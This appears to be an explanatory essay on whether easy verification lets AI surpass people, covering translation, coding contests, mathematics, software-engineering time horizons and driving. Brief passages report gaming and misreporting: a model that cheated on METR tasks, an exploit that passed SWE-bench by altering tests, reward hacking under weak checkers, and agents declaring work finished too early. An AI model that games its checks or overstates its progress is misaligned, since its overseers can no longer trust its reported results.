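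Abundant text was enough to bring AI level with working professionals at translating ordinary prose in well-resourced languages, but AI did not go on to surpass them by much. The evidence better fits a task with little room for improvement beyond professional quality than a plateau in AI progress. This makes translation a weaker test than it first appears of the hypothesis that AI races past people when its work is easy to check, because the limited room for improvement would have prevented a large lead even if checking had been easy.

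A better experiment would start with two human translations of the same new documents, one from an ordinary agency and one from distinguished translators with an editor and plenty of time. Professional translators would compare these with the output of the best system from each of the past several years, without knowing which was which. If they clearly preferred the distinguished translators' work and rated the successive systems equally below it, progress would have stalled. If they couldn't separate any of the translations, the next step would be to measure how well readers understand a manual, how quickly they read a contract and how many finish a novel. If those results differed between translations, the raters had missed something. If they didn't, that would suggest little room for improvement remains. The experiment depends on human translations made without a machine, which are getting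 harder to find. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to start from machine output and planned to do without a human reference in many language pairs.

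## Cheap verification: programming contests and mathematics

A computer can test a short program in seconds and give the same verdict every time, whereas human raters judge translations slowly and often disagree. If fast, consistent checking leads AI to overshoot human level, programming contests and mathematics should show it. Neither has an opponent, so a system can't learn them by playing against itself, as AlphaZero learned chess.

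### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of the cheap-verification hypothesis is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Inventing a diet takes seconds, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years. People can make checking easier by preparing an answer key for a contest mathematics problem, or a good set of test cases that saves them from reading through a program's code.

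Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. People agree on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a shorter list. A system can practise a task if the environment is resettable (the system can start again after each attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Wei takes resetting for granted, but many tasks don't allow it. For example, a company can't launch the same product twice to customers who have never heard of it.

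Neither list includes human level, but a proof checker's result, like the result of a game, doesn't depend on how good people are at the task, so it can still guide a system that has passed the best mathematician. For a one-off problem, the system doesn't even have to learn anything general. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one.

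Wei's main evidence for the law is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. But he observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. His sample contains almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so the history of particular fields is a better test.

### Learning from a checker

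Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe a typical form of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which they used at the chipmaker NVIDIA. It repeats four steps:

1. The model takes 64 programming problems and writes 16 solutions to each.
2. A computer runs all 1,024 programs on test cases. A program earns a reward r of 1 if it gets full credit and 0 otherwise.
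3. The training procedure compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch.

The comparison in the third step uses a quantity called the advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 attempts' rewards. If four of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

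Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 200 tries. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

1 − (199/200)¹⁶ ≈ 0.077

The model therefore learns from the problem only about once in every 13 times it comes up. If what it learns from this problem or similar ones raises its success rate to 1 in 20, the problem becomes useful 56% of the time. At 1 in 2, it is useful almost every time. Progress can thus accelerate once it has started. But if the model solves a problem only once in a million tries, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 would contain a success, so the model would almost never learn from the problem, even with a perfect checker.

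Developers therefore choose problems near the limit of a model's ability. For *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a proof-writing model only on problems that an earlier version had solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

### From the median contestant to first place

In a programming contest, people write programs, and an automatic judge checks whether each one gives the right output on hidden test cases within time and memory limits. AI took about four and a half years to go from the level of the median contestant to beating a field of the world's best.

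| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaCode | About level with the median contestant |
| 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | 85th percentile on the contest site Codeforces |
| 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Codeforces rating of 1673, 89th percentile |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Codeforces rating of 2724, 99.8th percentile |
| 2025 | OpenAI system | Second in the AtCoder heuristic final |
| July 2026 | OpenAI system | First in both AtCoder finals |

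The two ratings come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which tested models on simulated contests. GPT-4o, which was not trained in long reasoning, was rated only 808 on the same contests. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for most of the improvement.

The paper also shows how much a checker can help after training. A version of o1 specialised for programming took part in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world contest for secondary-school students. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that contestants are allowed, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model could already write many of the solutions but couldn't identify the correct ones. The later o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions. It had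 learned to check a fast program before submitting it, by writing a second program that was slow but simple and comparing their answers.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, holds an annual world final in two divisions. Problems in the heuristic division have no known perfect answer, so contestants compete for the best score. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's system in that division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, which asks for exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems.

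Winning one contest is much easier than being the best overall. In December 2025 an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest, at a cost of about $1,300. But its rating across all its contests would have placed it only 66th among active competitors.

The July 2026 results were much more one-sided. OpenAI's system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the runner-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. One of the system's developers said it could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. In the heuristic division, Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score. That suggests some of its lead came from speed, and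 that with more time people might also have solved the two algorithm problems they missed.

At the IOI a few weeks later, a system built by Ficek and colleagues scored 535.4 out of 600, while the top contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. It kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it ran on as many as 760 specialised chips. Five later runs with a simpler method scored between 495 and 546. Since IOI contestants are still at school, the AtCoder finals are better evidence that AI has surpassed the best humans.

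Reinforcement learning explains less of the IOI result than one might expect from verifier's law. Ficek and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage on a smaller model, using the 2025 problems. Imitating a stronger model's worked solutions raised its score from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 percentage points. The model that competed in 2026 had no extra reinforcement learning for programming, although it was built from a model already trained with checkable rewards.

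The checker helped more during the contest. In each round, the system wrote 200 or more programs, submitted ten and used their scores to write better ones. Over five rounds, this raised the score of an earlier version of the large model from 344 to 502 on the 2025 problems.

### From olympiads to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is also for secondary-school students. In 2024 two DeepMind systems together scored one point below the gold-medal threshold. In 2025 a Google model and an OpenAI model each reached gold by solving five of the six problems. In 2026 Moshkov and colleagues entered a system built from openly available models, and official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold.

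Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests harder mathematics, and its Tier 4 problems are research-level and can take experts weeks. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*), and in September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%.

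The last jump was smaller than it looks because the test had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 of the 48 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% therefore means 40 right answers out of 41. If right answers to all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to score, the highest possible score on the old version would have been about 60%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 right answers would have been 62% of the 29 sound problems. Even so, AI went from solving almost none of the tier to almost all of it in 14 months.

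Unlike Tier 4 problems, whose authors already knew the answers, unsolved problems can show how far AI has gone past people. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered million-dollar prizes. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by coordinating about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. In November, mathematicians had a proof of the hypothesis itself, found with AI.

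These results go beyond what any person had achieved, but they are a selection of successes. A fixed list of problems gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on a website devoted to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. That is far below the 98% on Tier 4, but people had solved none of these problems when the test began.

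### Matching an answer and checking a proof

The two FrontierMath tests also use different grading methods. On Tier 4, the system submits a final answer, such as a number, and a program compares it with the answer key. On the Erdős problems, the system must write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones.

| Method | What can go wrong | Example |
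|---|---|---|
| Matching the final answer | The reasoning or the key is wrong | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Checking a proof in Lean | The formal statement differs from the intended question | FrontierMath Erdős |
| Human graders | Grading is slow, and graders miss gaps | IMO |
| AI graders | The grader shares the author's mistakes | The search for proofs by Moshkov and colleagues |

Answer matching takes little effort but requires someone to know the answer, so it can't confirm the solution to an open problem. It can also reward a lucky guess, though this seems to be uncommon on hard problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on 25 school-level problems that one model rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, at least one of these solutions used valid reasoning.

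AI graders can read ordinary prose, but they make mistakes that repeated grading doesn't remove. Moshkov and colleagues' system accepted a proof only if 16 AI judgements all called it complete and correct. By the end of the contest, it estimated its total at about 32 points, while the official score was 30. A separate panel of AI graders also scored too generously, giving credit on two problems for proofs that the official graders considered almost worthless. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by related models, so checking worked best between different model families.

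Lean removes most of this uncertainty, which matters more as AI produces more proofs. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* cites the financier Alexander Gerko, who warned in August 2026 that there weren't enough mathematicians to process the results already arriving. Even after a computer confirms that a proof is valid, people still have to decide whether the theorem is interesting.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

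Reinforcement learning rewards only what a model already produces. Some researchers conclude that it makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, which would limit how far it could take a system past people. They test this using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one increased the range of problems it could solve.

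Consider a model that solves problem A once in 200 attempts and problem B once in 100. Suppose training raises its success rate on A to 50% but reduces it to zero on B. With one attempt per problem, average success rises from 0.75% to 25%, which makes the model far more useful. With 256 attempts per problem, average success falls from 82% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve B.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that such a fall doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so hurt its performance on other problems. Some problems that a model had failed 256 times in a row became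 solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain. Most of the damage came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, the success rate with one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the rate with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Longer training may also help. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning produced strategies that the original models lacked, and that the trained models solved some tasks on which the originals failed however many attempts they had. Progress then stalled after thousands of training steps, and NVIDIA researchers restarted it by increasing the number of attempts per problem. This is to be expected, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a group of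 200.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old video game, so no model could have seen solutions in it. A small model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then it improved suddenly and ended up solving nearly all of them. In a separate set of tasks, trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

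*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at old ones. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 98% per step, it will succeed 13% of the time. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in a number puzzle, where trained models combined familiar subtasks in arrangements they had not practised.

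Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models doing arithmetic and concluded that training had changed their final outputs but not how they represented errors internally. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes a middle position, describing reinforcement learning as sharpening what a model can already do while possibly adding abilities at the edge of its competence. This view fits the evidence best, although the most detailed experiments used models far smaller than those that won contests.

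The solved open problems don't show whether reinforcement learning does more than make rare successes common, because reinforcement learning, training on human text and extensive search may all have contributed. They do show that the combination can produce proofs that no person had found. Making rare successes common could be enough for AI to overshoot human level, if those successes are better than anything people produce.

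### When the checker is wrong

A system trained with a flawed checker, like one trained with a flawed translation metric, can learn to raise its score without doing better work. For example, if a contest problem has only a few weak test cases, a program can pass them all and still give wrong answers on other inputs.

A checker's small error rate does more damage on harder problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution but also 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If it is right once in 200 attempts, 20,000 attempts produce 100 correct solutions and 199 wrong ones that the checker accepts, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong solutions. At the frontier, where successes are rare, the checker's error rate has to be much lower than the model's success rate. Lean comes close to this standard, but AI graders usually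 don't.

A checker can also reject good work, for example when its answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found its grader had marked correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong. In 2025, Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had argued that the models of the time would fail to solve many of the test's problems however often they tried. But Epoch's review of the whole test in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*), so part of the apparent limit on AI was probably due to faults in the test.

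### Why decades of tests were not enough

Easy verification is not enough for AI to master a field. Programming contests have used automatic judges for decades, and computers have been able to check formal proofs since around 1970, but AI went decades without mastering either field.

Progress also required a system that sometimes succeeded. A program that typed 200 characters at random would produce a particular solution about once in 10³⁹⁵ tries. Even if a problem had trillions of different solutions, it would never produce one. Language models learned from huge amounts of human code and mathematics, which raised their success rate on many problems high enough to give a checker correct solutions to reward.

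Ficek and colleagues found that the starting point matters a lot. When they skipped the imitation stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, 30 steps of training raised the small model's score from 21.7% to only 24.9%. Cai and colleagues found that even a little imitation can help. In each of three rounds, they gave their models worked solutions to about 20 problems at or beyond the edge of the models' ability, then applied reinforcement learning. The success rate with 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

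Abundant human examples therefore brought AI to the point where it sometimes succeeded, and checkers then helped it improve further. This is also why verifier's law is a poor guide to when AI will first become competent at a task. Wei limits the law to tasks that are possible to solve, but a task can be solvable in principle and still offer nothing to learn from. For example, a computer can instantly check a guess at a long random password, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how to make a better one.

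## Professional software work: where automatic checks run out

Programming contest organisers give every competitor a precise problem and a judge that returns a verdict in seconds. Professional programmers write code in the same languages, but tests capture only part of what makes their work good. Software is therefore the closest thing available to a controlled experiment on the cheap-verification hypothesis, because the same AI models, trained on the same human code, do all the tasks, while how hard the work is to check varies from task to task.

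Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ("SWE" stands for software engineering), sorts tasks into three classes by who can check them:

- *Self-checkable tasks* let the AI find out cheaply, while it works, whether its work is right. An agent making a program faster can run the old and new versions side by side and compare their output.
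- *Hidden-check tasks* allow an AI company to mark attempts automatically in training, but the AI can't easily check its own work. An agent fixing a bug may have to guess which behaviour the program's owners want, because it can't see the tests that will decide.
- *Judgement tasks* have no good automatic check. Examples are deciding how to organise a large program so that other people can maintain it, or which feature is worth building.

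Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more between self-checkable and hidden-check tasks than between hidden-check and judgement tasks, though he doesn't quantify the smaller drop. Much of the advantage of easy checking therefore seems to come from the AI checking its work as it goes. If easy checking helped mainly by supplying rewards in training, we would expect the larger drop to be between hidden-check and judgement tasks, because a company can train on hidden-check tasks too.

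### A gap of 20 where Greenblatt expected 4

In early 2026 Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon of the best public models was about 20 times longer on self-checkable tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's suite of software tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4, and thought well over 100 was plausible. The estimated horizon on the self-checkable tasks was between a month and several years of human work, for an AI with a budget similar to the cost of hiring a person. Twenty times METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is near the bottom of that range.

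The explanation is that the agent works in a loop, writing tests, attempting the task, running the tests and repairing whatever failed, for as long as the budget lasts. Several agents can write separate sets of tests, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't spoil the whole project. A bad decision wastes time but rarely makes the project fail, because a later test usually exposes it.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous mistake at random, on average once in every 17.3 hours' worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

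p = e^(−t/17.3)

which falls to 50% at 12 hours. If tests catch three-quarters of those mistakes in time for a repair, the horizon rises fourfold, to 48 hours. Catching 95% of them raises it twentyfold, to 240 hours, and catching 99% raises it to 1,200. Each halving of the share that slips through doubles the horizon, so an agent that gets steadily better at noticing its errors gains more and more hours. Greenblatt thinks this kind of acceleration has already begun on self-checkable tasks.

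The model oversimplifies by implying that the 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon. Greenblatt predicted that at the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. A gap that large makes sense if agents nearly always manage some projects and nearly always fail at others. METR found a similar pattern among its own tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

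### What the estimate rests on

Some of the evidence for the factor of 20 is private. Greenblatt set agents to work on two undisclosed software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 person-years, after spending an hour or two writing guidance. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they came close to matching or beating a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and missing features in others. The other project seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was poor, and the agents tended to declare the work finished too early and needed reminders to continue. Making months of useful progress on a project of several years is impressive, but a time horizon is supposed to measure the length of tasks that agents can complete.

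Greenblatt also tried the agents on an AI research problem that was already well optimised. Although progress was easy to check, the agents made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth, because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

AI is particularly well suited to rebuilding an existing program, because the original shows what the new version should do. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot explained that this works because a computer can check the result against the original. AI surpasses people here in speed and cost, since nobody can do better than a perfect copy. The comparison doesn't measure whether the new source code is pleasant to read.

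These projects may also be less "long" than they look. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The same objection applies to a game whose functions an agent can reconstruct one by one. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, is harder to divide because a change that fixes one input can break another. Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely alone, and Greenblatt counts it among the public evidence. But the essay also observes that much software consists of many different small jobs, and that programs built around difficult algorithms or many simultaneous processes are much harder to build step by step.

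The factor of 20 therefore reflects how easily the work divides as well as how easily the agent can check it. The distinction matters for the cheap-verification hypothesis, though it may not matter to an employer. An agent that completes a thousand independent two-hour jobs has shown great persistence, but no more skill than a two-hour job requires.

### METR's horizons in late 2026

METR's suite lies between the extremes because a program can mark its tasks, but the agent often can't see the marks. In METR's updated estimates from November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), the leading models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level.

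The one-week figure is less certain than it sounds. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. By the summer of 2026, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. Human times for the longer tasks in the November update are still mostly estimates, and in January METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

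Measuring the rest would be expensive. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make it. According to ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, if METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon would become 17 hours or 92.

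Cheating can change the estimate even more. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

Horizons on real work appear to be much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which would put the estimates at roughly nine hours and six hours.

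Greenblatt estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and the companies' internal tasks was only a factor of 2 or 3. This conflicts less with Naam's figure than it seems to, because Greenblatt's estimate is for a 50% success rate. On METR's tasks, success typically falls with task length at a rate that puts the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon. If success on company work fell half as steeply, because tasks of the same length varied more in difficulty, the 80% horizon would be about a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon. A threefold gap at 50% would then become a fifteenfold gap at 80%. That would still leave part of Naam's gap unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from Naam's method, which infers METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and some may be a real difference.

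### Code that passes and code that people accept

Code that passes its tests is often still not good enough for the people who maintain it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench. Their reasons were poor code quality and departures from the project's conventions. For example, a new function might work perfectly but repeat code that already exists elsewhere, so the next person to fix a bug in that code has to fix it in both places.

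A time horizon is very sensitive to this change of standard. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, an agent that always passed the tests would have its changes accepted only half the time, and a real agent, which sometimes fails the tests, would have no 50% horizon. Human contributors get rejected too, but they can usually revise their work after a review, and a fair comparison would let agents do the same.

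Trials of developer productivity measure whether AI saves people time once they have read and corrected its work. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster, which is a reason not to rely on programmers' impressions of these tools. A follow-up with later tools suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the result unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Neither trial provides much evidence about the agents of late 2026, which can work alone for far longer.

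The best models still fall short on tasks that require judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use in their research, and the staff found none of the tests good enough. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the same month, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

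Progress on this work hasn't plateaued yet. In November, METR rated the test designs of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar". Counting only the designs that staff were willing to use would have missed this improvement, because the count would have been zero in both years. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can say with much confidence how fast models are improving at them. Greenblatt thinks judgement improves more slowly than other abilities because, outside the fields where companies apply a lot of reinforcement learning, it comes mostly from the early stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Greenblatt estimates that progress at that stage is two or three times slower than AI progress overall.

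### What still differs between the tasks

Self-play can't explain the gap, since none of these tasks has an opponent. Neither can the quantity of human code, because every task draws on the same supply. The best remaining explanation is the ability to check the work, and the results fit it. Agents do best where they can test their own work, worse on METR's tasks, and worst at producing what companies and maintainers want.

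But easily checked tasks also tend to be more clearly defined, because someone who can write a good test for a task has usually worked out exactly what the task is. METR's tasks, for instance, come with complete instructions, while an employee often relies on old conversations and long familiarity with the code. Clear instructions might explain part of the advantage on these tasks even if the agent never ran a test.

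There is also at least one awkward case. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), using data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the company's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. One can test inference code by timing it and comparing its output with a slower version's, so easy checking alone would not have predicted so many failures. Full-scale testing may be expensive, which would move this work towards the harder classes, but the code may also simply be difficult to write.

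A direct experiment would give agents the same projects and instructions but let only half of them run the tests. If the horizon were 20 times shorter without the tests, the ability to check work along the way would explain nearly all of the gap. If it were only 3 times shorter, most of the gap would have to come from clearer instructions, work that divides easily and less need for new ideas.

### Can AI supply the missing checks?

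A task's class isn't permanent. Someone may build a check for it, and AI may be able to do the building. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, had agents write a checking program from the task and its starting files, before any attempt existed and without a model answer. They compared its verdicts with those of the official checker using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, so perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. They counted missing verdicts as wrong. With the model they tested most, their system scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands.

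The generated checkers erred mainly by rejecting good work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. For training, this may do less harm than accepting bad work, since the solutions that pass are still correct. It is a more serious fault if the aim is to surpass people, because a checker that accepts only the expected form of an answer will tend to reject unusual solutions that no person would have thought of.

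Checks written by people have faults as well. When 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those that passed the screening, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. One exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in a part of the system that the agent could alter.

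Another approach is to have an AI judge approve or reject the finished work. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) compared a judge with a program check on 80 attempts at simulated airline customer service. The judge approved 10% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes. Such errors again do the most damage when successes are rare. At these rates, if an agent succeeds one time in 20, about 71% of the attempts the judge approves are failures. All four wrong approvals came from repeated attempts at one task, so they were not random errors that averaging would remove.

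A judge can also stop working without anyone noticing. One in Wang and Qi's own product had a vague instruction to give training data a lower score when a few tasks dominated it. It returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and reported no error. Replacing the instruction with a definite limit, such as a maximum of 0.10 if one task makes up more than half the data, made the judge respond to imbalance.

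Graded checklists apply the same remedy more widely by breaking "is this good?" into specific questions, each worth points. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one for agents that shop, book and search on the web. An AI writes the checklist from the task alone, because a checklist written after seeing the agent's attempt tends to suit whatever the agent did. The verifier then looks in the screenshots for evidence on each question and searches separately for unwanted side effects, such as a warranty the user never asked for. It wrongly approved 1% to 8% of failures, compared with at least 22% and 45% respectively for two older AI judges.

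Building it also took judgement. A human expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments. An AI agent starting from scratch reached about 70% of the expert's quality in roughly a day, then levelled off without finding the most important design decisions. When the agent started from the expert's version instead, it improved that version.

Web tasks are also easier to judge than the structure of a large program. Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier against human raters and found that it agreed with them as often as they agreed with each other. A check this good could help AI surpass human programmers, because programmers can often recognise better code than they would have written. But it would not reward improvements that the raters could not see.

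## Driving: slow feedback and rare failures

A software test can expose a mistake within seconds, but most driving mistakes have no visible consequence. A car that follows too closely usually doesn't crash. Developers can record as much ordinary driving as they like, but very little of it contains the crashes they most need to learn about.

In the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers are in a crash that sets off an airbag about once every 620,000 miles (1.61 times per million miles). Because these crashes are so rare, recording whether one happened in each mile of average driving takes about 30,000 miles to yield one bit of information, as much as the result of a single chess game between equals. Engineers also study more common events, such as near misses and hard braking, but these are indirect evidence, because a car can brake more smoothly without becoming less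 likely to hit a child who runs into the road.

Examples of recovering from dangerous situations are also scarce, because good drivers rarely get into them. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a model trained to copy experts steered too little when it started near the edge of the road, and it drifted off. The same model trained by self-play, where such situations are common, slowed down and returned to its lane.

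### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

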